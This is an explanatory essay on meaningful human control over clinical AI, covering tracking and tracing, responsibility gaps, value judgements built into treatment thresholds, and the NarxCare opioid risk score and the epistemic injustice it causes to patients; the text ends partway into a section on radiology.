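# Meaningful Human Control over Clinical Decision Support and Diagnostic AI

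## What does meaningful human control over a clinical AI mean?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to make, or help make, a diagnosis, risk estimate or treatment recommendation for a patient. Meaningful human control over an automated system is enough control for humans to be morally responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons in the 2010s, when campaigners and diplomats demanded that people stay in charge of decisions to use force. Philosophers then defined it more precisely. Writers on medicine began to borrow it around 2016, because doctors too must answer for what happens when they act on the output of machines whose workings they cannot follow.

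*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical case that shows the difficulty. A radiologist suspects from a patient's X-ray that a tumour is malignant. An AI system that is more accurate and less biased than human readers classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so this time defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment comes too late. Without the system, the radiologist would have kept to the correct first judgement.

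Responsibility for this error is hard to assign, because everyone involved has an excuse and nobody can sensibly blame the software. The radiologist made the call, but had good evidence about which of the two readers is usually right. The developers built something that outperforms specialists, and they cannot explain why it failed on this film. The hospital bought a product that helps patients on average. Doctors already anticipate the problem, and in November 2026 *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that they are seeking legal protection.

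### Kinds of clinical AI

The radiologist in this case uses an image reader, which takes a scan or photograph and returns a label, a probability or a marked region. Developers train a network on images whose diagnoses they already know, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match, and then test it on new images. A Google project that Lang and colleagues describe used 91,000 mammograms for training. Most products on the market are for radiology. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025, 331 of them in that year. Radiology made up 77.5% of those authorised from 2023 to 2025. The count includes devices that hospitals may buy, whether or not they use them.

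When an AI reads a medical image, a person can usually look at the same image and form their own view. That person need not be a radiologist. For example, an emergency physician or neurologist may act on the output of a tool that sorts urgent scans.

Risk scores give doctors less to check against. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) mentions tools that predict which intensive-care patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such a score condenses many entries in the patient's record into one number about the future. A doctor can compare it with their own sense of the patient, but there is no image to reread. With a language-model assistant, the clinician describes a case in ordinary prose and gets back a diagnosis, a plan or a draft note, often with reasons attached. The clinician shapes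 the answer by deciding what to ask and what to leave out.

Some systems diagnose without a clinician, for example by grading photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Humans design, approve, buy and configure the system before it is used. Afterwards, a specialist sees the patients it refers, but not those it wrongly passes as healthy.

Braun, Hummel and colleagues, in *Towards meaningful human control*, order the roles of clinical AI by degree, from an auxiliary tool akin to a stethoscope, through a more integrated and nearly autonomous role, to full automation. A product's official place on that scale can be misleading. Clinical decision support is supposed to give a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while leaving the decision to the clinician. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 article, distinguishes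 support from "effective decision influence", and the line between them depends on what happens on the ward. If clinicians routinely defer to the system, or the hospital makes it awkward to depart from its output, the system in effect makes the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice while discounting evidence against it, can cause this without anybody intending it.

### Guidance control, from one person to a system

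The most developed theory of meaningful human control starts from a 1998 account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked what kind of control people need over their own actions to be morally responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists about responsibility, so they think we can be responsible even if everything we do has a causal explanation. On their account, responsibility depends on the "mechanism", the process in a person that leads to the action. They call the required control guidance control, and it has two parts.

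The mechanism that produces a person's behaviour must be moderately reasons-responsive. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, if there were strong reasons to do otherwise, the mechanism would register them and lead the person to act on them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) illustrates a failure of this condition with an agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help, agrees that helping is right, but cannot go out. The person's mind causes the behaviour but does not respond to reasons in the way that responsibility requires. The test concerns the dispositions of the mechanism actually at work, not whether the person could have arranged for different circumstances.

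The mechanism must also be the agent's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons fluently, but those reasons are someone else's. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people own a mechanism when they have taken responsibility for it. This means they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them because of those effects, and both beliefs rest on their evidence in an appropriate way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the procedure is random and cannot blame the coin. A doctor who defers to a good model has also chosen the procedure, but because the model is much better than chance, deferring looks like sound practice, and it becomes easier to feel that the model is responsible for the outcome.

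Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main step was to treat the machine as part of the mechanism. They draw on a strand of cognitive science which holds that human thinking extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. If that is right, the whole arrangement of people, software, interfaces and rules has to respond to reasons. They adapt reasons-responsiveness into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing. Meaningful human control requires both.

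The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. In the original wording, the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". "Responsive" here means that the system's behaviour changes as those reasons change. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does.

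The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick thought that a true and justified belief may still fall short of knowledge, because a person could hold it by luck. The belief must also track the facts, so that the person would hold it if it were true and would not if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a classifier that told wolves from huskies with great success, but did so by relying on the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A skin-cancer reader that relied on, for example, the ruler that dermatologists lay beside suspicious moles would fail in the same way, and a high accuracy figure could hide the failure.

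Tracking requires a system to respond to both the facts and people's reasons. Suppose a system recommends surgery for a frail patient of ninety. It should have recommended something else if the scan had been clear, or if the patient had said they would rather live with the disease than have the operation. Image-reading software by itself handles only the facts. The radiologist, the referring doctor and the patient bring in the reasons, so the condition applies to the whole system of people and software, not to the software alone.

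A clinical AI can give a wrong result and still meet the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that probabilistic tools can meet it if they are reliable enough for the purpose, but they leave others to decide how reliable that is. Tracking also does not guarantee good conduct. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because breaking them brings an advantage. The weapon tracks the commander's reasons, and the commander is clearly culpable. A hospital that tuned a discharge tool to free up beds, knowing this would harm patients, would be in control of the tool in the same sense.

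The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that this person understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and possible effects. The person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and the role they occupy. The standard illustration is a drunk driver, who lacks proper control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. With machines, the responsible person may be someone other than the operator.

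It matters a good deal that the same person both understands the AI and accepts responsibility for its use. Developers might know that their model does badly on children's scans but regard its use as the doctors' business, while the doctors fully accept responsibility for their patients but have not heard about the problem. Nobody then has the knowledge and also accepts the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this case, with programmers and commanders, and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

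The phrase "in a position to understand" means that a doctor who ignored clear documentation cannot plead ignorance, but also that somebody must have produced the documentation. Before relying on a system, users have a duty to check whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly hard.

Whether the deferential radiologist is in control depends on what it means to understand a system's capabilities. The radiologist knows the system's track record and presumably knows that the patient's family will want answers. If understanding the system's capabilities means knowing how often it errs, tracing is satisfied. If it means being able to tell when a particular output might be wrong, that understanding is out of reach because of opacity, the fact that users, and often developers, cannot see why a model gave a particular output.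 The 2018 definition is compatible with both readings, and much of the argument about medical AI depends on which one is adopted.

### Why a human in the loop is not the test

Laws, guidelines and sales brochures often promise a "human in the loop", a person who approves or can stop what the system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this is not enough for control. The person may be able to influence one part of the process but not the morally important part. They may lack the information or the options to do anything useful, for example if their job is only to press a button when a light goes on. Or they may misjudge what the machine can do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that a supervisor cannot intervene effectively in a system that runs at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. A radiologist with a few seconds per film and a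 queue of hundreds is in the loop, but may be unable to notice a reason to disagree or to act on it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that meaningful human control does not require a human in the loop. They disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. In their view, a person can have control in the morally relevant sense over effects of their actions that occur far away or much later. An automated car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians may still be under control if engineers keep pedestrians off its road. By the same reasoning, a retinal screening system could be under meaningful human control with no doctor looking at individual images, if people who understood its limits had restricted it to the patients and cameras it handles well, sent everyone else to a human reader, and accepted responsibility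 for the results.

This condition is demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders who only follow existing targeting procedures would meet it, because formal responsibility does not give a person the understanding the condition requires, and people who depend on computers may feel less responsible for the consequences. Hospital managers are probably no better placed. Control in this sense is a connection between the system's behaviour and human reasons, rather than the causal connection between operator and machine that engineers usually have in mind, so a signature at the bottom of a report is weak evidence of it.

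### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being held responsible. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term in 2004, argued that a person can be held responsible only if they could know and control what would happen. Systems that learn make prediction and control very difficult, sometimes impossible. He concluded that society must either give up such systems or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

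In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of at least four connected gaps. Matthias described a gap in culpability, meaning blameworthiness for wrongdoing based on intention, knowledge or control. The missed tumour is a medical example. This gap is older than learning software, since bureaucracies and companies had long produced harms to which many people contributed a little and nobody contributed enough to deserve the blame. Opacity makes it worse by giving each contributor another honest excuse.

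A gap in moral accountability can arise even when nothing goes wrong. People owe one another explanations of what they do, at least in some circumstances. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to the patient because it came from an opaque system. Even if the diagnosis is correct, the patient goes without an explanation, and the doctor comes to understand their own decisions less well.

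Public accountability is the duty of public agents to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. It fails when the real discretion moves to programmers and contractors whom the public cannot question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private firms that could not or would not explain errors in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. A public health service that ranked its waiting list with a vendor's secret model would likewise be unable to explain to a patient's family or a parliament why someone had waited so long.

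Finally, active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote certain shared goals and prevent harm. People can fall short of it because they do not see the duty. For example, a manager who buys a sepsis alarm may sincerely believe that its effects on patients are the manufacturer's concern. People can also see the duty but be unable to fulfil it. A junior doctor may know that an alert deserves questioning, but lack both the training to question it and the standing to resist a ward that expects everyone to comply.

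Not everyone accepts that responsibility gaps exist, or that they matter. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that we tolerate this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question, because nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution with AI. The corresponding argument in medicine is that, under the standard of care, a doctor who follows a validated tool does no wrong if the tool has become accepted practice. Others, such as Ezio Di Nucci, hold that whoever delegates a task keeps all the responsibility for it, which would leave the radiologist fully responsible.

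Lang and colleagues reject both arguments. The first assumes that meeting the standard of care is enough to make conduct morally permissible. The second fits someone who delegates a chore after making the real decision, but the radiologist was still weighing two judgements to reach a decision, and the collaboration is a reason not to place all the responsibility on one partner. They hold that the radiologist keeps the ordinary duties of a diagnostician, and that only what falls in the gap is nobody's responsibility.

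Even if the deniers' arguments succeed, they settle only who is to blame. They do not help the doctor explain the diagnosis or help anyone prevent the next error. Lang and colleagues' list of medical gaps is broader, covering anticipating which patients a tool will get wrong, explaining its output, accounting for harm afterwards, and correcting the fault so that it does not recur. Medicine takes correction particularly seriously, but with an opaque model no one can determine what caused a given misdiagnosis. Some philosophers would rather repair the concept of a responsibility gap than defend it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current notion defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

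### How medicine took up the idea

Braun and colleagues were among the first to ask what meaningful human control could mean for clinical decision support. Their proposal, as Pozzi and Santoni de Sio summarise it, has three aspects. The first, a legal one, is that the loop should include a human whom others can hold accountable for decisions made with AI. The second is that patients should have a say in who uses their data and for what, and Braun and colleagues suggest treating them as co-managers of that data. The third is clinicians' authority to judge when to follow a recommendation and when to decide independently.

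On this last point, Braun and colleagues question whether clinicians can still decline to use AI, or override it by acting against its output, as expectations of it rise. They answer that this depends partly on how strong the evidence is that relying on the system serves this patient better than the alternatives. Even strong evidence leaves some risk and uncertainty, which clinicians and patients should deliberate about together. This seems right but incomplete, because it does not say what a clinician should do when that deliberation leads to a different decision from the output of a more accurate system, which is the deferential radiologist's predicament.

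In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed how the wider health literature used the term. They searched five databases for publications up to 27 September 2021, added a published collection of AI ethics guidelines, and included 42 records. Of these, 28 gave the concept only one or two paragraphs. The reviewers coded 168 passages by categories such as who enables control, who exercises it and what it is for, and in every category most passages were unspecific. Only 8 records mentioned tracking and tracing, although the records that discussed conditions for control agreed that these two were central.

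Where authors did name people, they mostly described designers as making control possible (19 mentions) and clinicians as exercising it (25). Patients appeared as controllers five times. Almost nobody said who should check afterwards whether there had been any control. In a few passages, authors doubted the ideal itself, arguing for instance that in some surgical emergencies the patient might do better if a robot acted without human control.

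Hille and colleagues propose dividing the subject into enabling, exercising and evaluating control, with each feeding back into the others. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, from 2026, adopts this scheme and treats the European Union's AI Act as necessary but insufficient for good care. Philosophers tend to say that clinicians are responsible for an outcome only if they had control. Hille and colleagues add that clinicians, and presumably others, have a prior responsibility to see that control exists, so its absence may itself be someone's failure.

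They warn of two further gaps, in the debate rather than in responsibility. The theoretical gap is that people treat meaningful human control as a finished concept, though no one has worked out what makes control meaningful in health, where many parties have different values and claims. The labelling gap is the risk that people will use the label "under meaningful human control" to justify using a system. A hospital could have control over a tool and still be wrong to use it, and the label would then do harm by discouraging people from asking whether the tool should be used.

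The search ended in 2021, before language-model assistants were in wide use, so the figures are weak evidence of how authors write now. The complaint about vagueness is less dated, and Pozzi and Santoni de Sio make it against these two works themselves. They argue that the framework of Braun and colleagues gives no concrete way to assess whether clinicians are in control in a particular use of a system, and that the review does not specify the conditions under which they would be. They return to the 2018 theory because its conditions can serve as design requirements. They focus on tracking, one of its two conditions, because it requires designers and hospitals to ask whose reasons the system ought to follow. Their example is an AI system for pain management.

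## Whose reasons does a clinical AI respond to?

The tracking condition does not by itself settle whose reasons are relevant, and in a hospital many people have conflicting reasons. Consider software that recommends whether a woman should have chemotherapy after surgeons have removed a tumour. She wants to live and to keep the feeling in her fingers. Her oncologist wants to follow the evidence without doing her needless harm. A hospital manager has a fixed number of infusion chairs to fill. Her insurer would rather not pay for treatment that does nothing. The developer wants good figures to show buyers, and lawmakers have decided how much proof the product needs before anyone may sell it.

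Most of these reasons are respectable. A manager who worries about chairs, for example, is worrying about other patients. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio hold that whose reasons count depends on the setting, and in the case they study, they tentatively choose patients and doctors. They include patients on principle, because medicine has moved away from paternalism, in which patients simply received care. They also hold that having a responsible human far up the chain, such as a lawmaker, is not enough, because lawmakers cannot answer for what happens between a particular doctor and patient. They warn that when some people cannot make themselves heard, relevant reasons get confused with dominant ones. Software can therefore respond to somebody's reasons and still fail the tracking condition.

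### Near and distant reasons

In a 2020 paper on cars that switch between human and automated driving, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sorted reasons by how close they are to the machine's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake now is a near reason. The plan to be home by six is more distant, and the public's interest in safe roads is more distant still. Distant reasons are more general and govern behaviour over longer periods, usually by shaping the nearer ones.

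In the chemotherapy clinic, a near reason might be the oncologist's decision this morning to postpone a dose because the patient's blood count has dropped. The treatment plan is a more distant reason, followed by the hospital's policy and then the national guideline. Patients also have reasons at every distance. The patient may feel sick today and want to stop treatment, but also want to be alive and playing the piano in five years. Nearer reasons are not necessarily more important, and she might later be grateful to a doctor who reminded her of the longer aim.

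Developers and managers build distant reasons into the software before any patient arrives, when they choose what the model will predict, which records it will learn from and when it will recommend action. Near reasons arise in the clinic, and they have an effect only if someone there can act on them. If the woman mentions that she is a pianist, and this changes neither the recommendation nor what the oncologist does with it, the system does not track that reason, even if it follows the guideline perfectly.

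### The value judgement inside a threshold

Many clinical tools estimate a probability and recommend treatment once it passes a cut-off. The cut-off sets how much one kind of harm counts against another. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out the reasoning for doctors in 1975. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is sick, *B* the net benefit of treating a sick person and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment brings benefit *B* with probability *p* and does harm *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. That is positive when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*).

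For the chemotherapy tool, "sick" means that surgery left some cancer behind. Suppose that *H* is 1 and *B* is 9. Only their ratio matters, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A clinic that uses this threshold accepts that up to nine people will get a pointless course of chemotherapy for each person who gets a course that helps.

Suppose the model puts the pianist's risk at 15%. Some chemotherapy drugs damage the nerves in the fingers, so she weighs the harm of needless treatment three times as heavily as the designers did. Her *H* is 3, which makes her threshold 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. By the designers' values, treating her is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1, or 0.5, and the software recommends it. By hers, it is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 3, or −1.2. Even if she accepts the 15% estimate, a clinic that follows the fixed threshold treats her against her values, along with everyone who shares her priorities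 and has a risk between 10% and 25%. The fixed threshold can also advise against treatment that a patient would want. A father of small children might weigh the harm a third as heavily as the designers did. He would want treatment at any risk above about 4%, but the software would advise against it until his risk reached 10%.

Designers of real products make such choices. Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* describes a score for opioid harm sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The score's designers deliberately tolerated many false alarms, and doctors should expect only about one in ten flagged patients to be a true case. That is an average over everyone flagged, so the chance is probably lower for a patient who only just sets off the flag. The designers accepted that about nine patients would wrongly come under suspicion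 for each true case found, and those patients had no part in the decision.

The formula also depends on an accurate probability. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's score in three large health systems. The score ranked patients well by risk but missed most of those who came to harm, and it underestimated their risk. A doctor could ask a patient carefully about her values, weigh them against an underestimated risk, and still reach the wrong decision.

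In 2019, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall used IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, to argue that medicine risks returning to paternalism if the value judgements in such systems are fixed and hidden. The computer, instead of the doctor, would then decide what is best for the patient. She concluded that medical AI should be value-flexible, meaning that a patient's own goals can change what it recommends. For the pianist, this could be as simple as a screen that shows the 15% estimate and the assumed ratio of harm to benefit, and lets her and her oncologist change the ratio. McDougall also thought that a well-designed system could prompt doctors and patients to talk about what the treatment is for.

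Her argument seems right about chemotherapy, but it has limits. Few patients arrive knowing that they mind a harm three times as much as average, and their answers may depend on how the doctor phrases the question. Value-flexible software therefore requires a conversation that many clinics don't have time for. Some thresholds also should not depend entirely on the patient's values. Needless antibiotics breed resistant bacteria that infect other people, and a health service has good reason to count that harm even if the patient does not.

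### Predicting the wrong thing

Developers make another value judgement when they decide what the model should predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers had used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. But Black patients had poorer access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and they had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

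Insurers and managers have good reason to want spending forecasts, and the algorithm served that reason by predicting costs well. A patient's reason for wanting extra care is illness, and the algorithm responded to illness only so far as past spending had followed it. This could happen without anyone being prejudiced against Black patients. The cut-off also had little to do with the problem, because lowering it would have admitted more patients in the same distorted order.

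### NarxCare

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio chose opioid prescribing as their main case because patients can know about their own pain in a way that a database cannot capture. American states run prescription drug monitoring programs, which record the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. According to Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), these programs were set up for law enforcement purposes and with law enforcement funding. NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), turns the records into separate scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, plus an overall overdose risk score, each from 000 to 999.

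Doctors can hardly miss NarxCare scores, which can appear in a patient's record beside height, weight and allergies (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023, *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support*). More than 20 states and five of the six biggest pharmacy chains use NarxCare, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*.

#### What goes into the score

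Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, relying on Oliva, write that the score uses a history of sexual assault, a criminal record and the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. Oliva also lists payment in cash and the number of doctors and pharmacies the patient uses. The evidence for these inputs varies a lot.

The count of doctors and pharmacies is undisputed. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) describes technical documents that the company released in September 2023. The overdose score comes from a logistic regression, a standard formula that weights its inputs and turns the total into a probability. The inputs include opioid doses over various periods and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies. Wang and colleagues do not list distance, cash or trauma among them.

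The claim about sexual assault is the weakest. Oliva's references concern states that added criminal-justice and child-welfare information to their databases, which does not establish that a history of assault raises anyone's score, and Oliva grants that nobody outside the company knows how it weighs such information. Bamboo Health denies that NarxCare has ever contained criminal, sexual-assault, insurance-claim or health-record data, and says that its analytics leave out payment method. But its older publicity is hard to reconcile with these denials. Maia Szalavitz's 2021 report for *Wired*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, quotes company material stating that the overdose model "may include" claims, health records and criminal-justice data. Oliva also cites a 2017 company presentation in which paying cash raised the score. The inputs may have changed between products and years,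 and patients cannot find out which ones applied to them.

Counting a patient's doctors is troubling enough to make the case against the score, even without the lurid inputs. A soldier posted to a new base, or a patient whose doctor retires, acquires another prescriber for innocent reasons. So does a patient whose doctor drops them because of a high score, and the search for a replacement may then push the score higher. People with cancer see many specialists. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a study in which 20% of the patients flagged for "doctor shopping" had cancer, and present this as a finding about NarxCare. But the study applied a common definition of doctor shopping to prescription records, and Buonora and colleagues say only that NarxCare likely uses something similar.

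#### How accurate is it?

Buonora and colleagues found that Bamboo Health bases its claim that NarxCare improves outcomes on one study, which compared NarxCare scores with a questionnaire on drug use in patients from Ohio and Indiana. The study found a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13%. False positives were most common among people with worse pain and those who were disabled, retired, widowed or on leave.

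Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the overdose model from its published inputs, using California's prescription records and a national database of insurance claims. The company reported a precision (the proportion of flagged patients who have the outcome) of 0.75, while the rebuilt versions ranged from 0.01 to 0.32. The figures are not directly comparable, because the company's model learned from overdose deaths in a Midwestern state and the rebuilt versions had to predict addiction treatment or opioid-related diagnoses. Wang and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the company's figure is wrong, but they do show that outsiders following the published description cannot come close to it.

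#### Whose reasons shaped it

Oliva's most telling point is that NarxCare does not follow what happens to patients after a doctor cuts their medication, so nobody gets an alert when such a patient dies by suicide or goes to an emergency department in unbearable pain. American opioid prescriptions fell by 60% between 2012 and 2019, and in 2020 overdose deaths reached a record, mostly because of illicit drugs. Neither trend shows what effect NarxCare had. But judging it only by whether prescriptions fell would count the decline in its favour and ignore the deaths.

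The system therefore responds well to a distant reason of police and lawmakers, who want fewer pills in circulation, and poorly to the patient's near reason, which is pain. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also suspect a business motive, because scores suit a style of management that judges care by its efficiency. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* examines the opioid industry's influence on tools such as NarxCare by searching an archive of more than three million industry documents.

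Prescribers have their own reasons, including fear. According to Oliva, most states require prescribers to check the database, not to follow the score, so Pozzi and Santoni de Sio overstate the law when they write that the regulations in many states implicitly bind doctors to follow the recommendation. But doctors run far less risk by refusing a patient than by prescribing, because the Drug Enforcement Administration uses the same data to decide whom to investigate, and a doctor it considers an overprescriber may face anything from the loss of a licence to prison.

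Buonora and colleagues, three of them physicians, worry that fear of criminal liability may override their best judgement, and they note that many doctors kept cutting opioids abruptly even after a reassuring Supreme Court ruling in 2022. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio observe that liability, which is supposed to make professionals take responsibility for their decisions, here rewards them for handing those decisions over.

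### Epistemic injustice

In 2021 Szalavitz reported on a woman in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb. A hospital discharged her because of a high score, without letting her explain. It later turned out that her record included drugs a vet had prescribed for her pet.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio regard this as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. It can be testimonial, when prejudice leads a listener to give someone less credibility than they deserve, as when a doctor assumes that women exaggerate pain. It can also be hermeneutical, when people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience. Fricker's example is postpartum depression before medicine had a name for it. Pozzi had already argued in *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023) that scores like NarxCare's cause testimonial injustice,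 since doctors use them to judge whether to believe the patient.

Discounting what a patient says is not always unjust, since some patients do lie to get opioids, and a doctor can trust a score over a stranger without being prejudiced. But a score justifies doubt only in proportion to its accuracy, and NarxCare's agreement with the drug-use questionnaire was poor to fair. Prejudice can also affect whom doctors believe. Oliva cites a study of one emergency department in which 57% of Black patients received painkillers, against 74% of white patients with similar complaints of pain. A high score could give a doctor who already doubts Black patients' reports of pain a respectable reason to keep doubting them.

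Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which epistemic injustice keeps patients' reasons out of the system, and so prevents tracking.

They call one the objectification constraint, in which clinicians treat the patient as a source of data, like a blood sample, rather than as someone with something to tell them. The woman with the pet is the clearest example, and interviews provide some further evidence. Clinicians said they declined to prescribe when a new patient's profile worried them, except for acute conditions they could verify. Chronic pain is rarely verifiable in that way.

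The capacity constraint is psychological. Patients whose doctors repeatedly disbelieve them may lose confidence in what they know and become less able to explain it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this with Iris Marion Young's argument that girls throw a ball differently because they have absorbed what others expect of them, not because of their anatomy.

Under the self-silencing constraint, patients could explain themselves well but decide not to. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this testimonial smothering, which means limiting one's account to what the listener seems able to take in. A patient who expects the doctor to trust the score may answer only yes or no to questions about symptoms and keep the rest private.

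There is less evidence for these last two constraints. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio mostly argue that they are easy to imagine. Oliva reports a survey in which more than half of opioid patients said an experience with a monitoring program had left them feeling criminalised, stigmatised or humiliated, and 43% reported more pain and a worse quality of life as a result. Oliva also cites research showing that patients who sense distrust are less open about their symptoms. This makes self-silencing plausible, but it does not show how much the score adds to the distrust that pain patients faced long before it existed. The constraints still matter for control, because a reason that the patient never voices cannot influence the doctor or the software.

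Patients have few other ways to be heard. They cannot see their NarxCare reports, although Bamboo Health points out that they can request the underlying state records and ask for corrections. A correction would have helped with the pet's prescriptions, but it would not help a cancer patient with accurate records and a high score. In 2023 the non-profit Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the Food and Drug Administration to take NarxCare off the market. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds, though according to Inside Health Policy it promised to look into the matter. Pendo and Oliva (2024) argue that patients could challenge this kind of scoring as disability discrimination.

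### Patients as co-reasoners

McDougall's proposal gives patients a say over values. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, think this is too little, because it leaves the doctor and the machine to determine the facts. They draw on the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill, for whom reasoning is a joint activity among "fellow workers" who listen to one another and give reasons the others could accept. On their view, patients should help interpret a clinical AI's output as well as state preferences about what to do with it.

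Patients can contribute without medical training, largely by asking questions, such as why the software reached its conclusion or whether it took last year's operation into account. People who know they will have to justify a decision, but not what they will have to say, tend to reason more carefully. Salloch and Eriksen hope that patients' questions will put this pressure on doctors who might otherwise accept automated advice too readily. They note that telling doctors about that tendency, or making them more accountable in other ways, has had little success. Their remedy is a reasonable conjecture from research on accountability, but hospitals would have to try it to find out whether it works.

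Salloch and Eriksen anticipate the complaint that inviting patients to reason asks too much of sick people. They answer that the invitation does not make patients liable for the result, because a person can be owed reasons, and be entitled to ask for them, without taking the blame. Their reply addresses blame better than effort. A patient in severe pain may want a doctor who decides well and explains briefly, and the patients whom NarxCare serves worst may have learned to distrust any invitation to speak. Salloch and Eriksen do accept that the method must vary with the patient and the setting, and that some decisions belong to committees with patient representatives. A committee is probably the better place to question a cut-off that applies to thousands of people.

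### Do overrides already solve the problem?

A defender of NarxCare can reply that tracking is a condition on the whole system, which includes the doctor. Bamboo Health makes a similar argument when it says that the score should never be the sole reason for refusing a drug and that the decision "remains with the provider". If the doctor listens to the patient and overrides the score, the patient's reasons have counted, however crude the software is.

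This is correct in principle, and some doctors do resist. *Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), an ethnographic study of NarxCare based on interviews, documents and observation in clinics, found clinicians refusing the scores, anticipating them or adapting them to their own ways of working, but unable to escape them entirely. The study calls the risk contagious because doctors' reputations and careers became tied to the scores of the patients they treated. Doctors who put themselves at risk by overriding a score will do so only for the patients they are surest of, who are unlikely to be strangers with complicated histories.

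An override also depends on what the doctor can see. If the screen gives the pianist's risk as 15% and the cut-off as 10%, her oncologist can tell that the call was close and that the risk to her fingers could decide it. If the screen reads only "chemotherapy recommended", the oncologist has no reason to ask. Doctors also cannot override a recommendation that never reaches them. A patient whom the cost algorithm ranked too low for extra care might never have come up for discussion. An override also usually applies only to that consultation. If a doctor prescribes despite a patient's score, the pharmacist who opens the same report still finds that score.

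Overrides can make a system respond to patients' reasons, but only when the patient can speak, the doctor can see what the software assumed, and the doctor can easily disagree with it. All three conditions are in doubt with NarxCare.

### Does image reading need the patient's voice?

NarxCare may be a convenient example for Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, because clinicians cannot assess pain without asking the patient about it, whereas a scan's findings do not depend on what the patient says. They concede that in radiology, extracting data while the patient lies still seems unproblematic and testimony might play a subordinate role.

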